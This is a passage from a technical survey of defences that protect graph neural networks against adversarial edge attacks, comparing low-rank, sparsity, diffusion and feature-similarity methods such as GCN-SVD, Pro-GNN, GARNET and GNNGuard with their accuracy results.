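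Entezari and colleagues found a similar effect in t-PINE, an older method that compresses the graph and a second graph of feature similarities into a short list of numbers for each node. When each list had 32 numbers, Nettack lowered t-PINE's accuracy on the targets only from 74% to 72% on Citeseer and from 68% to 64% on Cora-ML, but from 87% to 30% on Polblogs. They suggest that accuracy fell further on Polblogs because the targets have more neighbours, which gives Nettack a larger budget. Longer lists made t-PINE more vulnerable, which fits the idea that compression provides the protection.

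LowBlow is an attack on GCN-SVD from the same researchers. It takes the difference between the attacked and clean adjacency matrices, replaces some of its leading singular values and vectors with those of the clean graph, and adds the result back to the clean graph. It does the same with the features. This puts the perturbation in the components that GCN-SVD keeps, and GCN-SVD's accuracy is roughly half what it is under Nettack.

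Entezari and colleagues argue that a defender would notice LowBlow because it changes the degrees of the best-connected nodes enough to fail a statistical test. When they allowed only changes that preserve the distribution of degrees, the disturbance moved back to the trailing components. They conclude that unnoticeable attacks are high-rank. That conclusion is too general to draw from one attack. LowBlow modifies Nettack's output, whereas the adaptive attacks covered later search for the edges that do the most damage after truncation.

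### The cost of a small r

Metattack is a harder test because it spreads its changes over the whole graph. Jin and colleagues ran GCN-SVD against it and chose $r$ from 5, 10, 15, 50, 100 and 200 by validation accuracy. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs, in per cent. The last column is for a GCN they trained without edges, so it classifies each node only by its own features.

| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN-SVD, no attack | GCN, 25% Metattack | GCN-SVD, 25% Metattack | No edges |
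|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.50 | 80.63 | 47.53 | 52.06 | 62.12 |
| Citeseer | 71.96 | 70.65 | 56.94 | 57.18 | 63.75 |
| Polblogs | 95.69 | 95.31 | 49.23 | 48.66 | 51.79 |
| Pubmed | 87.19 | 83.44 | 75.50 | 82.72 | 84.14 |

On Cora, GCN-SVD is 2.9 points less accurate than the undefended GCN without an attack and 4.5 points more accurate under the heaviest attack. At a 20% attack budget, it is slightly less accurate than the GCN on Cora (58.94% against 59.56%) and clearly less accurate on Citeseer (58.55% against 62.03%). Its best result is on Polblogs at a 5% budget, where it reaches 89.09% and the GCN only 73.07%. At a 25% budget, a model that ignores the edges is more accurate than GCN-SVD on all four graphs.

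Jin and colleagues say GCN-SVD's results are weak because it was designed to defend against targeted attacks. The rule for choosing $r$ supports this, since it covers only the few changes around one target. A 25% budget on Cora allows 1,267 changes. In the extreme case, an attacker could use 1,225 of them to join every node in one set of 35 to every node in another, which produces a singular value of 35. This is larger than Cora's own tenth singular value, which cannot exceed 32 because the squares of all its singular values add up to 10,138.

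On Pubmed, GCN-SVD's accuracy barely falls as the attack grows, possibly because the approximation leaves little of the graph to attack. Even with $r=200$, the average $P_{ii}$ on Pubmed is about 0.01, which would leave many nodes with very weak connections and make the GCN rely on their own features. Consistent with this, GCN-SVD's accuracy on Pubmed is close to that of the model without edges at every budget. On the clean Cora graph, it is 18 points higher than that of the model without edges, so the approximation must preserve useful structure there.

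Deng and colleagues compared GCN-SVD, with $r$ fixed at 50, to a plain GCN on Cora. GCN-SVD had lower accuracy on the clean graph (73.9% versus 81.4%) but higher accuracy under a 20% Metattack (62.4% versus 56.3%). Its clean accuracy rose considerably as they increased $r$. A smaller $r$ removes more of the attack but also more of the original graph, and the best value depends on the strength of the attack, which the defender does not know in advance.

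### Why the rebuilt matrix is dense

GCN-SVD restores low rank but loses sparsity, because each entry of $A'_r$ is a sum of $r$ products, which rarely comes to exactly zero. The attacked eight-node matrix has 30 zeros, while all 64 entries of its rank-2 approximation are non-zero. Some entries are even negative, with a weight of −0.06 between nodes in different groups that the false edge does not touch.

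The low-rank approximation is dense, so memory limits the size of the graph. Pubmed's adjacency matrix has 88,676 non-zero entries, but its low-rank approximation has 389 million, which take up 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. The approximation for ogbn-products, a benchmark graph with 2.4 million nodes, would need 24 terabytes. Deng and colleagues trained a GCN on the approximation of Pubmed, but ran out of GPU memory with GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance.

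A model that only multiplies by the approximation doesn't need to store it. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, keep the normalised adjacency matrix in factored form, $U_r\Lambda_rU_r^\top$, where $U_r$ holds the leading eigenvectors and $\Lambda_r$ their eigenvalues. For a GCN without ReLU, the prediction after $K$ rounds of blending is

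$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(U_r\Lambda_r^{K}U_r^\top XW\right).$$

A computer that multiplies the factors from right to left never has to form an $N\times N$ matrix. With the rank of 150 that Li and colleagues use for Pubmed, $U_r$ has about 3 million entries. Their method then slightly perturbs the eigenvalues and eigenvectors during training so that the network learns to tolerate such changes. The factored form removes the memory problem, but the negative weights and the false links to whole groups remain. A defender who wants to delete individual entries also has to compute them first.

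### GARNET

GARNET, the defence by Deng and colleagues, also begins with the leading components but returns a sparse graph. It computes the $r$ smallest eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the normalised Laplacian $I-D^{-1/2}A'D^{-1/2}$, with their eigenvectors $v_k$, and gives each node one row of the matrix

$$V=\left[\sqrt{|1-\lambda_1|}\,v_1,\ \dots,\ \sqrt{|1-\lambda_r|}\,v_r\right].$$

Since $1-\lambda_k$ is an eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix, $VV^\top$ is the low-rank approximation of that matrix whenever its leading eigenvalues are non-negative. GARNET uses a fast approximate search to join each node to the $k$ nodes with the nearest rows in $V$, without computing $VV^\top$. It uses $k=30$ on Cora and $k=50$ on the other graphs. Deng and colleagues describe the result as a sparse version of the dense matrix that GCN-SVD would produce.

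GARNET justifies its nearest-neighbour step by stating that the squared distances between the rows of $V$ for the two ends of each edge add up to at most $0.25r$ over the whole graph, so genuine neighbours should be close in $V$. The proof omits a factor, and the bound holds only after each row is divided by the square root of its node's degree. For a hub with four neighbours and $r=1$, the undivided sum is 0.5, twice the stated limit. The omission matters little where degrees are similar, but GARNET may lose genuine edges between hubs and nodes with few neighbours.

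The next step prunes the new graph. Deng and colleagues treat the columns of $V$ as random signals on the nodes and look for the graph under which those signals are most probable. An edge helps if its ends are far apart in the new graph's own spectral coordinates, $U$, but close together in $V$. GARNET therefore deletes edges for which

$$\frac{\|U_i-U_j\|^2}{\|V_i-V_j\|^2}$$

is below a threshold. In a fairly dense graph the numerator varies little, so their implementation skips it and deletes the edges whose ends are furthest apart in $V$. Pruning adds about 2 points of accuracy.

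On Cora, the rank of GARNET's graph is close to that of the clean graph, which is why Deng and colleagues call their approach "reduced-rank" instead of low-rank learning. But GARNET uses no information from the trailing components. The extra rank comes from turning a smooth matrix into a list of separate edges. A similar rank doesn't guarantee the same edges, so they also compared the nodes within two steps of five random nodes in the two graphs. GARNET recovered 94% of the nodes in the clean neighborhoods, and 65% of the nodes it found belonged to them.

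The table gives accuracy before and after a Metattack on 20% of the edges. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous, with only 23% and 22% of edges joining nodes of the same class.

| Graph and network | No defence | Low-rank approximation | GARNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 81.4 → 56.3 | 73.9 → 62.4 | 79.6 → 73.9 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 87.2 → 77.2 | 84.5 → 84.3 | 85.4 → 85.1 |
| Cora, GPRGNN | 83.1 → 74.3 | 81.6 → 78.5 | 82.7 → 81.3 |
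| Chameleon, GPRGNN | 61.4 → 53.2 | 47.3 → 45.1 | 61.1 → 60.0 |
| Squirrel, GPRGNN | 39.5 → 35.2 | 31.4 → 23.9 | 43.4 → 42.0 |

GARNET has the highest accuracy under attack in every row. Its advantage over plain truncation is greatest on the heterophilous graphs, and on Chameleon truncation lowers accuracy by 14 points even without an attack. Deng and colleagues attribute this drop to the negative weights, which interfere with how GPRGNN adapts to such graphs. GARNET connects nodes by their position in the graph rather than their features, so it can reproduce a heterophilous pattern. In the Chameleon graph it produces, 25% of edges join nodes of the same class.

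The comparison may favor GARNET, since Deng and colleagues used $r=50$ for both methods instead of tuning it separately for the low-rank approximation. The choice of network also matters a great deal. On Cora, an undefended GPRGNN performs as well under attack as a GCN with GARNET, possibly because Metattack computes its changes on a simplified GCN.

Under a version of LowBlow based on Metattack, GPRGNN reached 74.8% accuracy on Cora without a defence and 77.7% with GARNET, but only 26.0% with the low-rank approximation. Attacking the leading components thus made truncation far worse than no defence. GARNET depends on the same components, but it may have remained accurate because a node's 30 nearest neighbours change little when its coordinates shift.

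GARNET finished in four hours on ogbn-products, where truncation and Pro-GNN (the subject of the next section) both ran out of memory. When an attack designed for large graphs made half as many changes to the graph as it had edges, accuracy was 75.0% with GARNET and 62.7% with a plain GCN.

### ELR-GNN

GARNET fixes its graph before training begins. ELR-GNN, which Alchihabi, En and Guo (2023), in *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, introduced, continues to adjust the graph while the network learns. It computes the $d$ largest singular values $S_d$ and their vectors $U_d$, and starts from the estimate $A_d=U_dS_dU_d^\top$. The singular values then stay fixed, on the assumption that attacks leave the large ones alone, while training alternates between the network's weights and $U_d$. In each round ELR-GNN sets every entry of $A_d$ below a threshold $\epsilon$ to zero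 and normalises the result to obtain $\tilde{A}_d$. The updates to $U_d$ minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1\|A'-\tilde{A}_d\|_F^2+\lambda_2\|U_dS_d^{1/2}\|_F^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the classification error on the labelled nodes and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The second term keeps the learned graph close to the attacked one, and the third keeps the factors small.

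The starting estimate equals the truncated decomposition only if the leading eigenvalues are all positive, but an adjacency matrix without self-loops always has some negative eigenvalues. For a hub with $m$ neighbours that have no other edges, the leading eigenvalues are $\sqrt m$ and $-\sqrt m$. The formula turns the second into $+\sqrt m$, which cancels all the hub's edges and joins its neighbours to one another. Training may correct some of this error.

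Under a Metattack on 25% of the edges, ELR-GNN reached 76.7% accuracy on Cora, 73.2% on Citeseer and 76.7% on Polblogs, well above the figures for GCN-SVD. On the clean Cora graph it reached 80.7%, about the same as GCN-SVD, so it too loses some accuracy when there is no attack. It took two minutes on the attacked Cora graph, compared with one for GCN-SVD and almost 19 hours for Pro-GNN. However, it may not scale to large graphs. The threshold applies to every entry, so ELR-GNN as described still has to compute all $N^2$ of them, and the largest graph tested has only 2,485 nodes.

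Alchihabi and colleagues copied most of their comparison results from Jin and colleagues, but reran GCN-SVD when they measured running times. On Citeseer, GCN-SVD scored 64.8% in the new run and 57.1% in the copied results. The new run used the rank they had selected for ELR-GNN, so a different $r$ may account for much of the gap. Either way, part of ELR-GNN's lead in the main comparison depends on how well GCN-SVD was tuned.

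They also removed parts of ELR-GNN one at a time on Polblogs. With 25% of the edges changed, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 50.2% when $U_d$ started from random values instead of the singular vectors, and to 52.2% without the term that keeps the graph close to $A'$. Setting the threshold to zero lowered accuracy only to 75.9%, which is within the variation between runs. A threshold of zero still deletes negative entries, so this test covers only the removal of weak positive links, which seems to add little accuracy on Polblogs. Most of the protection there comes from the leading components and from staying close to the observed graph.

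## Learning a low-rank, sparse graph together with the network

GCN-SVD and GARNET clean the graph before training, so the labels cannot influence which edges remain. Pro-GNN, which Jin and colleagues proposed in 2020, learns the graph and the network's weights at the same time. It replaces the attacked adjacency matrix $A'$ with a matrix $S$ of edge weights between 0 and 1. Training moves $S$ towards low rank, sparsity and feature smoothness, while keeping it close to $A'$ and useful for classifying the labelled nodes.

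### Pro-GNN's objective

Pro-GNN looks for the graph $S$ and network weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\|A'-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat{L}X)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\theta,S),$$

where $S$ must be symmetric with entries between 0 and 1. The defender sets the strengths $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ by testing them on the validation nodes.

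The closeness term $\|A'-S\|_F^2$ rests on the assumption that the attacker changed only a small part of the graph. It penalizes removing a false edge as much as removing a genuine one, so any distinction between them has to come from the other terms.

The $\ell_1$ norm cannot do this alone. If the closeness term is the only other term in the objective, the weight $s$ of an existing edge minimises $(1-s)^2+\alpha s$, which gives $s=1-\alpha/2$ for every edge, false or genuine. A GCN divides by the total weight around each node, so a reduction common to all edges mostly cancels out. As $\alpha$ grows, each node relies a little more on its own features, and at $\alpha=2$ every edge disappears.

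The nuclear norm distinguishes between edges because it acts on patterns in the whole matrix. When the closeness term is the only other term in the objective, the nuclear norm lowers each singular value of $A'$ by $\beta/2$ and sets those smaller than $\beta/2$ to zero. It can also restore edges that the attacker deleted. For example, if the edge between nodes 1 and 2 is missing from the eight-node graph used earlier, $\beta=1.6$ gives it a weight of 0.42.

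The smoothness term compares the features $x_i$ and $x_j$ of joined nodes:

$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat{L}X)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2.$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the normalised Laplacian of $S$, and $d_i$ is the total weight of node $i$'s edges. If the squared difference for an edge is $\delta$ and the degrees stay fixed, this term and the closeness term together give the edge a weight of $1-\lambda\delta/4$, or zero if that is negative. Edges between dissimilar nodes therefore lose the most weight. This works only if the features are reliable, and Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker does not change them. They omit the term on Polblogs, which has no features.

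The last term is the GCN's error on the labelled nodes when it uses $S$ as its graph. Minimizing this term increases the weight of edges that reduce the error and decreases the weight of edges that add to it.

### One round of training

The nuclear norm and the $\ell_1$ norm have no gradient at some points, so Pro-GNN handles them in separate steps. It starts from $S=A'$ and random network weights, then repeats the following round, in which $\eta$ is the learning rate for the graph:

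1. Move $S$ a small step against the gradient of the closeness, smoothness and classification terms.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of $S$ and subtract $\eta\beta$ from every singular value, stopping at zero.
3. Move every entry of $S$ towards zero by $\eta\alpha$, again stopping at zero.
4. Average $S$ with its transpose, then raise negative entries to 0 and lower entries above 1 to 1.
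5. Keep $S$ fixed and update the network's weights with a few steps of gradient descent.

The eight-node graph shows how steps 2 and 3 work together. With a false edge between nodes 4 and 5, its singular values are 4.30, 3.79, 0.79 and 0.70. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 3.50, 2.99, 0 and 0. Truncation to rank 2 drops the same two components but leaves the other two at 4.30 and 3.79. The table gives the resulting edge weights, and its last column also shrinks every entry by 0.2. (Pro-GNN would spread reductions of this size over many rounds.)

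| Weight between | Attacked graph | Truncation to rank 2 | Singular values shrunk by 0.8 | Entries then shrunk by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes 4 and 5 (the false edge) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Node 4 and the rest of its group | 1 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Node 4 and the rest of the other group | 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Two untouched nodes in one group | 1 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Two untouched nodes in different groups | 0 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0 |
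| *Rank of the matrix* | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Shrinking the singular values lowers the false edge's weight more than truncation does, but it lowers the genuine edges' weights in nearly the same proportion. The false edge has 45% of the weight of node 4's genuine edges after truncation and 46% after shrinking. Jin and colleagues see a benefit in the nuclear norm reducing every singular value, because attacks enlarge them, but in this example reducing the leading values adds no protection.

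The improvement over truncation comes from shrinking the entries. The $\ell_1$ penalty subtracts the same amount from each edge weight, so it is selective only once another term has made the weights unequal. Here the nuclear norm has already made the false edge lighter than the genuine ones, so the subtraction removes a larger share of its weight. The false edge's relative weight falls to 29%, and the weak links between node 4 and the rest of the other group disappear. Subtracting 0.4 would delete the false edge and keep every genuine one.

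Shrinking the entries also returns the rank to 4, although the two smallest nonzero singular values are now only 0.16 and 0.09. Pro-GNN's graph is therefore sparse and approximately low-rank, while GCN-SVD's is dense and exactly low-rank.

### Results against Metattack, Nettack and random edges

Jin and colleagues trained on 10% of the nodes, used another 10% for validation and tested on the rest. The table shows average percentage accuracy on Cora over ten runs for different shares of edges changed by Metattack.

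| | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.50 | 76.55 | 70.39 | 65.10 | 59.56 | 47.53 |
| Pro-GNN without smoothness | 83.42 | 82.78 | 77.91 | 76.01 | 68.78 | 56.54 |
| Pro-GNN | 82.98 | 82.27 | 79.03 | 76.40 | 73.32 | 69.72 |

Pro-GNN loses about half a point on the clean graph, compared with almost three points for GCN-SVD, and gains 22 points under the heaviest attack. The version without the smoothness term does about as well as the full method up to a 15% attack budget, but is 13 points worse at 25%.

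The next table compares both versions at the 25% budget with a GCN that ignores the edges. The attack doesn't change the features, so this GCN has the same accuracy at every budget.

| Graph | GCN | No edges | Pro-GNN without smoothness | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.53 | 62.12 | 56.54 | 69.72 |
| Citeseer | 56.94 | 63.75 | 66.40 | 68.95 |
| Polblogs | 49.23 | 51.79 | 63.18 | – |
| Pubmed | 75.50 | 84.14 | 86.71 | 86.76 |

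On Cora, a defender using low rank and sparsity without smoothness would do better to discard the graph. On the other three graphs, the version without smoothness beats ignoring the edges, but the evidence varies in strength. The margin on Citeseer is 2.7 points, but the two results have standard deviations of 2.6 and 3.2 points. On Polblogs the comparison is very easy to win, because a model without edges or features cannot tell test nodes apart and can only guess between two classes. The margin on Pubmed is clear, at 2.6 points with standard deviations of about 0.1, but Jin and colleagues used an approximation of Metattack there to save memory and time.

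Even these figures overstate what low rank and sparsity achieve alone, since the version without smoothness still includes the classification term. Low rank and sparsity seem to be enough against light and moderate attacks on Cora, but not against heavy ones. One likely reason is that a large attack can create its own leading components, which the nuclear norm then keeps. Changing edges leaves the features clean, so the smoothness term becomes more valuable as the graph gets worse.

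Jin and colleagues used Nettack to attack test nodes with more than ten neighbours, allowing one to five changes per target. Pro-GNN was the most accurate method in most cases. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for budgets of the same size. With five changes, accuracy on the targets was 66.9% for Pro-GNN and 55.5% for a GCN on Cora, 71.3% and 47.6% on Citeseer, and 96.1% and 93.0% on Polblogs. The test is milder than the original Nettack experiments, which would have allowed thirteen changes to a node with eleven neighbours.

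Jin and colleagues also tested Pro-GNN on graphs with random edges added, up to as many as the graph already had. It was more accurate than every other method they tested at each level of added edges. Random edges, like those added in deliberate attacks, often connect different communities, so penalties on rank and density should work against both.

The learned edge weights provide more direct evidence. On Pubmed and Polblogs, Pro-GNN gave the edges inserted by Metattack much smaller weights than the original edges. The Polblogs result is more informative because Pro-GNN had no node features there, so it must have separated the edges using the graph's structure and the labels.

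### What each penalty contributes

Jin and colleagues tested the four terms one at a time on Cora and Citeseer, always keeping the closeness term. The nuclear norm gave the best results, and smoothness also did much better than an undefended GCN. The classification term helped mainly under light attacks, while the $\ell_1$ penalty made little difference until the attack was heavy.

The calculation for a single edge explains the last result. Without the other terms, the $\ell_1$ penalty lowers all edge weights equally, so it can only make the GCN rely less on the graph. This hurts when most of the graph is sound but helps when a quarter of the edges have changed.

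They also varied the strength of each term in the full method, on Cora with 10% of edges changed. A well-chosen $\beta$ raised accuracy by more than 10% compared with no nuclear norm. If that means percentage points, Pro-GNN without the nuclear norm was no better than an undefended GCN in this setting, whereas removing the smoothness term lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points. Accuracy also falls when $\beta$, $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ is too large, and increasing either $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ eventually removes all the graph's edges.

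The nuclear norm therefore provides most of the robustness under a moderate attack. This is consistent with the large loss at 25% when smoothness is missing, because the best single penalty may not be enough by itself. *Unsupervised Deep Graph Structure and Embedding Learning* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the single-term test with a related method, UPGNN. The nuclear norm was again the best single term on Cora, but under heavy attack no single term matched a classifier that used only the features.

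### Learning the graph before the network

Jin and colleagues argue that a graph cleaned in advance may not suit the classifier. They tested this with a two-stage version of Pro-GNN, which first learns $S$ without the classification term and then trains a GCN on it. The joint and two-stage versions had the following accuracy on Cora.

| Share of edges changed | 5% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 73.70 | 75.38 | 70.57 |
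| Joint learning | 82.27 | 76.40 | 69.72 |

Joint learning has a large advantage at 5%, but at 25% the difference is within the variation between runs. The two-stage version's 5% result is strange because it is below both the 76.55% of an undefended GCN and the same version's accuracy after three times as many changes. The chosen penalties may have been too strong for a lightly attacked graph, in which case better tuning would narrow the gap. The experiment supports using joint learning to avoid damaging a mostly sound graph, but it doesn't show that joint learning helps against heavy attacks.

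### Reducing the cost of repeated decompositions

Pro-GNN computes a full singular value decomposition in every round. The work grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so each decomposition takes about 500 times as much work on Pubmed as on Cora. Once its singular values have been shrunk, the matrix is also dense, like GCN-SVD's, at least until the next step removes the small entries. Alchihabi and colleagues describe heavy computation on dense adjacency matrices as a common drawback of effective defences, and their ELR-GNN avoids most of it by decomposing the matrix only once.

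*Speedup Robust Graph Structure Learning with Low-Rank Information* (2021) introduces LRGNN, which splits the attacked graph's adjacency matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part, then minimises the rank of the first and suppresses the second. The paper claims robustness comparable to the best methods with much less computation, especially on large graphs.

Pro-GNN assumes that the clean graph is sparse, whereas LRGNN uses the sparse part of its split to hold whatever does not fit the low-rank pattern, which should include the attacker's changes. Like truncation, this split can remove genuine edges that fit the pattern poorly along with the false ones.

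Shen and colleagues use a similar split in AUPGNN, the faster version of UPGNN:

$$A'\approx ZWZ^\top+E,$$

where $Z$ has $N$ rows and $r$ orthogonal columns, $W$ is a small $r\times r$ matrix and $E$ is sparse. The nuclear norm applies only to $W$, so each decomposition takes work proportional to $r^3$ instead of $N^3$. With $r=50$, this would reduce the work per decomposition on Cora by a factor of about 120,000. The measured speed-up was only about tenfold, presumably because the other steps then take up most of the time. AUPGNN was also slightly less accurate than UPGNN in most cases, and Shen and colleagues tested neither on a graph larger than Cora.

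### UPGNN and learning without labels

UPGNN keeps Pro-GNN's closeness, $\ell_1$, nuclear-norm and smoothness terms, and shrinks singular values and entries in the same way. It replaces the classification term with one that needs no labels. The network turns each node into an embedding, a short list of numbers, which a scoring function uses to distinguish the features of the node's neighbours from those of randomly chosen nodes. Training rewards embeddings that make this distinction easy and that are similar for nodes the learned graph joins strongly. Labels are used only afterwards, to train a simple classifier that predicts classes from the finished embeddings.

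Shen and colleagues do not compare UPGNN with Pro-GNN, but their figures for the GCN and GCN-SVD are identical to those of Jin and colleagues, so we can reasonably compare results across the two papers. On Cora, Pro-GNN leads by 82.3% to 78.1% at a 5% budget, and UPGNN leads by 71.4% to 69.7% at 25%. On Citeseer, Pro-GNN is slightly ahead at every budget above zero. On Polblogs, Pro-GNN leads by 86.0% to 78.0% at 15%, and UPGNN leads by 68.2% to 63.2% at 25%. On Cora and Polblogs, at least, using labels to shape the graph seems to help less as the attack grows heavier, which agrees with the two-stage experiment.

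Because its embeddings don't depend on labels, UPGNN can also be used for other tasks. When grouping nodes without labels, it placed 70.0% of Cora's nodes correctly, compared with 68.1% for the best earlier method, but it did slightly worse than that method on Citeseer.

### Using longer paths as a second reference

Pro-GNN's closeness term ties the learned graph to the attacked one, which is a poor reference when many edges are false. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning*, therefore also keep the learned graph close to powers of the attacked one. If $\hat{A}'$ and $\hat{S}$ are the normalised matrices of the attacked and learned graphs, their closeness term is

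$$\sum_{k=1}^{3}\eta_k\,\|\hat{S}-\hat{A}'^{\,k}\|_F^2,$$

where $\eta_k$ sets the strength of each part. The other penalties are the same as Pro-GNN's.

An entry of the $k$-th power reflects the number of $k$-step paths between two nodes. In the attacked eight-node graph, where every node has a self-loop, node 4 has four two-step paths to each of the other nodes in its group but only two to node 5, so the false edge has half the weight of a genuine one in the squared matrix before normalisation. The difference would be greater in larger complete groups. In a sparse citation network, however, many genuine neighbours have no other neighbour in common, and their edges would get no more weight than false ones.

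The results fit this account. At a 25% budget, the method improves on Pro-GNN by less than 2 points on Cora and Citeseer, but by almost 20 on Polblogs, where nodes have 27 neighbours on average. When Yang and colleagues used one power of the matrix at a time, the original matrix was the best reference under light attacks, and its square and cube were better under heavy ones. The Cora comparison calls for caution because their list of datasets gives the size of the full graph, while their figures for other methods match those that Jin and colleagues obtained on its largest connected component.

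### Diffusion models that clean or extend the graph

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use diffusion models, which learn to reverse a gradual process of adding noise. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025) removes noise from the attacked graph step by step. One component keeps the result close to the original graph, and another uses node features to remove what remains of the attack.

*Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) goes further in dropping Pro-GNN's assumptions. Its method, DiffSP, trains a network to recover a graph from a noisy version and does not assume that the graph is low-rank or smooth in its features, but it does use a type of diffusion that preserves sparsity, partly to save computation. DiffSP addresses evasion attacks, where the defender has a clean graph to learn from. In the poisoning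 attacks that Pro-GNN addresses, only the attacked graph is available for training.

RGDM, the defence by Wang and colleagues, also works without a clean graph, but it keeps the attacked graph and adds to it. An encoder first compresses each node and its neighbourhood into a vector, using a learned mask to leave out suspicious edges. A diffusion model then generates new vectors for each class, and a decoder turns these into synthetic labelled nodes with edges to the real ones. The low-rank penalty is the sum of the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$ after the first $r_0$, where the rows of $Z$ are the nodes' vectors. Unlike the nuclear norm, it does not penalise the leading eigenvalues.

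The defender can train any classifier on the extended graph. Wang and colleagues tried a GCN, Pro-GNN and SG-GSR, a newer defence. The table compares accuracy after Metattack changed 25% of the edges. The papers report the same figures for the undefended GCN, apart from rounding.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 47.5 | 56.9 | 49.2 |
| GCN without edges | 62.1 | 63.8 | 51.8 |
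| GCN with RGDM | 61.4 | 62.8 | 56.5 |
| Pro-GNN (no smoothness term on Polblogs) | 69.7 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Pro-GNN with RGDM | 72.3 | 70.2 | 66.9 |
| UPGNN | 71.4 | 68.3 | 68.2 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 71.5 | 70.8 | 83.0 |
| SG-GSR | 77.8 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
| SG-GSR with RGDM | 79.1 | 75.3 | 88.8 |

RGDM raises the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 14 points, but still leaves it slightly below a GCN that ignores the edges. The stronger defences gain only 1 to 4 points. Part of the benefit comes from the synthetic nodes serving as extra training examples, which helps even without an attack. On the clean Cora graph, RGDM improves the GCN by 1.7 points.

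How the generator learns from an attacked graph also affects accuracy. *Diffusion on Graph* (Wang, Liu and Yang, 2025) generated synthetic nodes to enlarge the training set, but it was not designed for attacked graphs. When Wang and colleagues later added its nodes to the attacked Cora graph, SG-GSR's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 75.6%. Selecting edges during encoding raised it to 76.6%, the low-rank penalty to 77.4%, and a decoder that reproduces only the selected edges to 79.1%.

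The sparsity term also matters more than the low-rank penalty in tests with the GCN. Removing the low-rank penalty lowers accuracy on the attacked graphs by 0.7 to 2.5 points, while removing the sparsity term lowers it by 3.2 to 4.7. In Pro-GNN, by contrast, the nuclear norm mattered more and the $\ell_1$ penalty did little by itself. The results probably differ because RGDM's sparsity term follows a mask that has already singled out particular edges, while Pro-GNN's $\ell_1$ penalty applies equally to all edges.

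## Making the graph sparser by removing suspicious edges

GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN adjust weights throughout the adjacency matrix. A simpler defence deletes only the edges that look false, so the graph stays sparse and takes little memory to store. But a defender can't work out which edges to delete just from knowing that real graphs are sparse. Attacks barely change the density of a graph like Cora. Even a defender who knew that an attacker had added 50 edges to it, and who deleted 50 at random, would remove on average half of one false edge and more than 49 genuine ones. The $\ell_1$ penalty in Pro-GNN did little by itself against light attacks for much the same reason. Every pruning defence therefore needs a second criterion for ranking the edges.

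### Feature similarity and GCN-Jaccard

Wu and colleagues found their criterion by experiment. They used Nettack on a node that a GCN had classified correctly with high confidence, and the GCN then misclassified it with 99.8% confidence. Their only change after that was to let training adjust the edge weights, starting from the attacked graph. The GCN then classified the node correctly with 91.2% confidence. Training had given low weights to most edges between the target and nodes with dissimilar features. The target shared some features with each of its genuine neighbours, so the attack had added every neighbour that shared none.

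Their defence, GCN-Jaccard, skips the learning step and deletes such edges before training. It uses the Jaccard score, which divides the number of features that two nodes share by the number that at least one of them has:

$$J_{u,v}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}.$$

Here $M_{11}$ counts the features present in both nodes, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those present in only one. For example, three papers with a vocabulary of six words might have the feature vectors $u=(1,1,0,1,0,0)$, $v=(1,0,0,1,1,0)$ and $w=(0,0,1,0,1,1)$. Papers $u$ and $v$ share two of the four words that occur in either, so their score is 0.5, while $u$ and $w$ share none and score 0. With the threshold of 0 that Wu and colleagues used, the defence deletes an edge between $u$ and $w$ and keeps one between $u$ and $v$.

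The threshold has to be low because even related papers have few words in common. In the Nettack example described earlier, the attack disconnected its target from a fairly similar paper whose score was only 0.113.

Wu and colleagues tested 40 target nodes, chosen as in the GCN-SVD experiments. Under Nettack, the defence raised the share of correctly classified targets from 2.5% to 60.0% on Cora-ML and from 2.5% to 77.5% on Citeseer. GCN-SVD reached 64% on Citeseer in a similar test. The Cora-ML results are harder to compare because the graph that Wu and colleagues call Cora-ML has the 2,708 nodes of Cora. Without an attack, pruning barely changed accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer, although these averages leave out runs with unusually low accuracy.

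The method needs node features, as *DefenseVGAE* (2020) points out, so it cannot defend Polblogs, which has none. A threshold of zero is also a weak filter against global attacks that don't rely on completely dissimilar pairs of nodes.

### GNNGuard

GCN-Jaccard compares the original features once. GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, introduced, compares nodes again in every layer, using the representations that the network has computed so far. The similarity $s_{uv}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two representations. GNNGuard turns it into a weight for neighbour $v$ in the blend of node $u$:

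$$\alpha_{uv}=\frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{v'}s_{uv'}}\cdot\frac{n_u}{n_u+1},\qquad \alpha_{uu}=\frac{1}{n_u+1},$$

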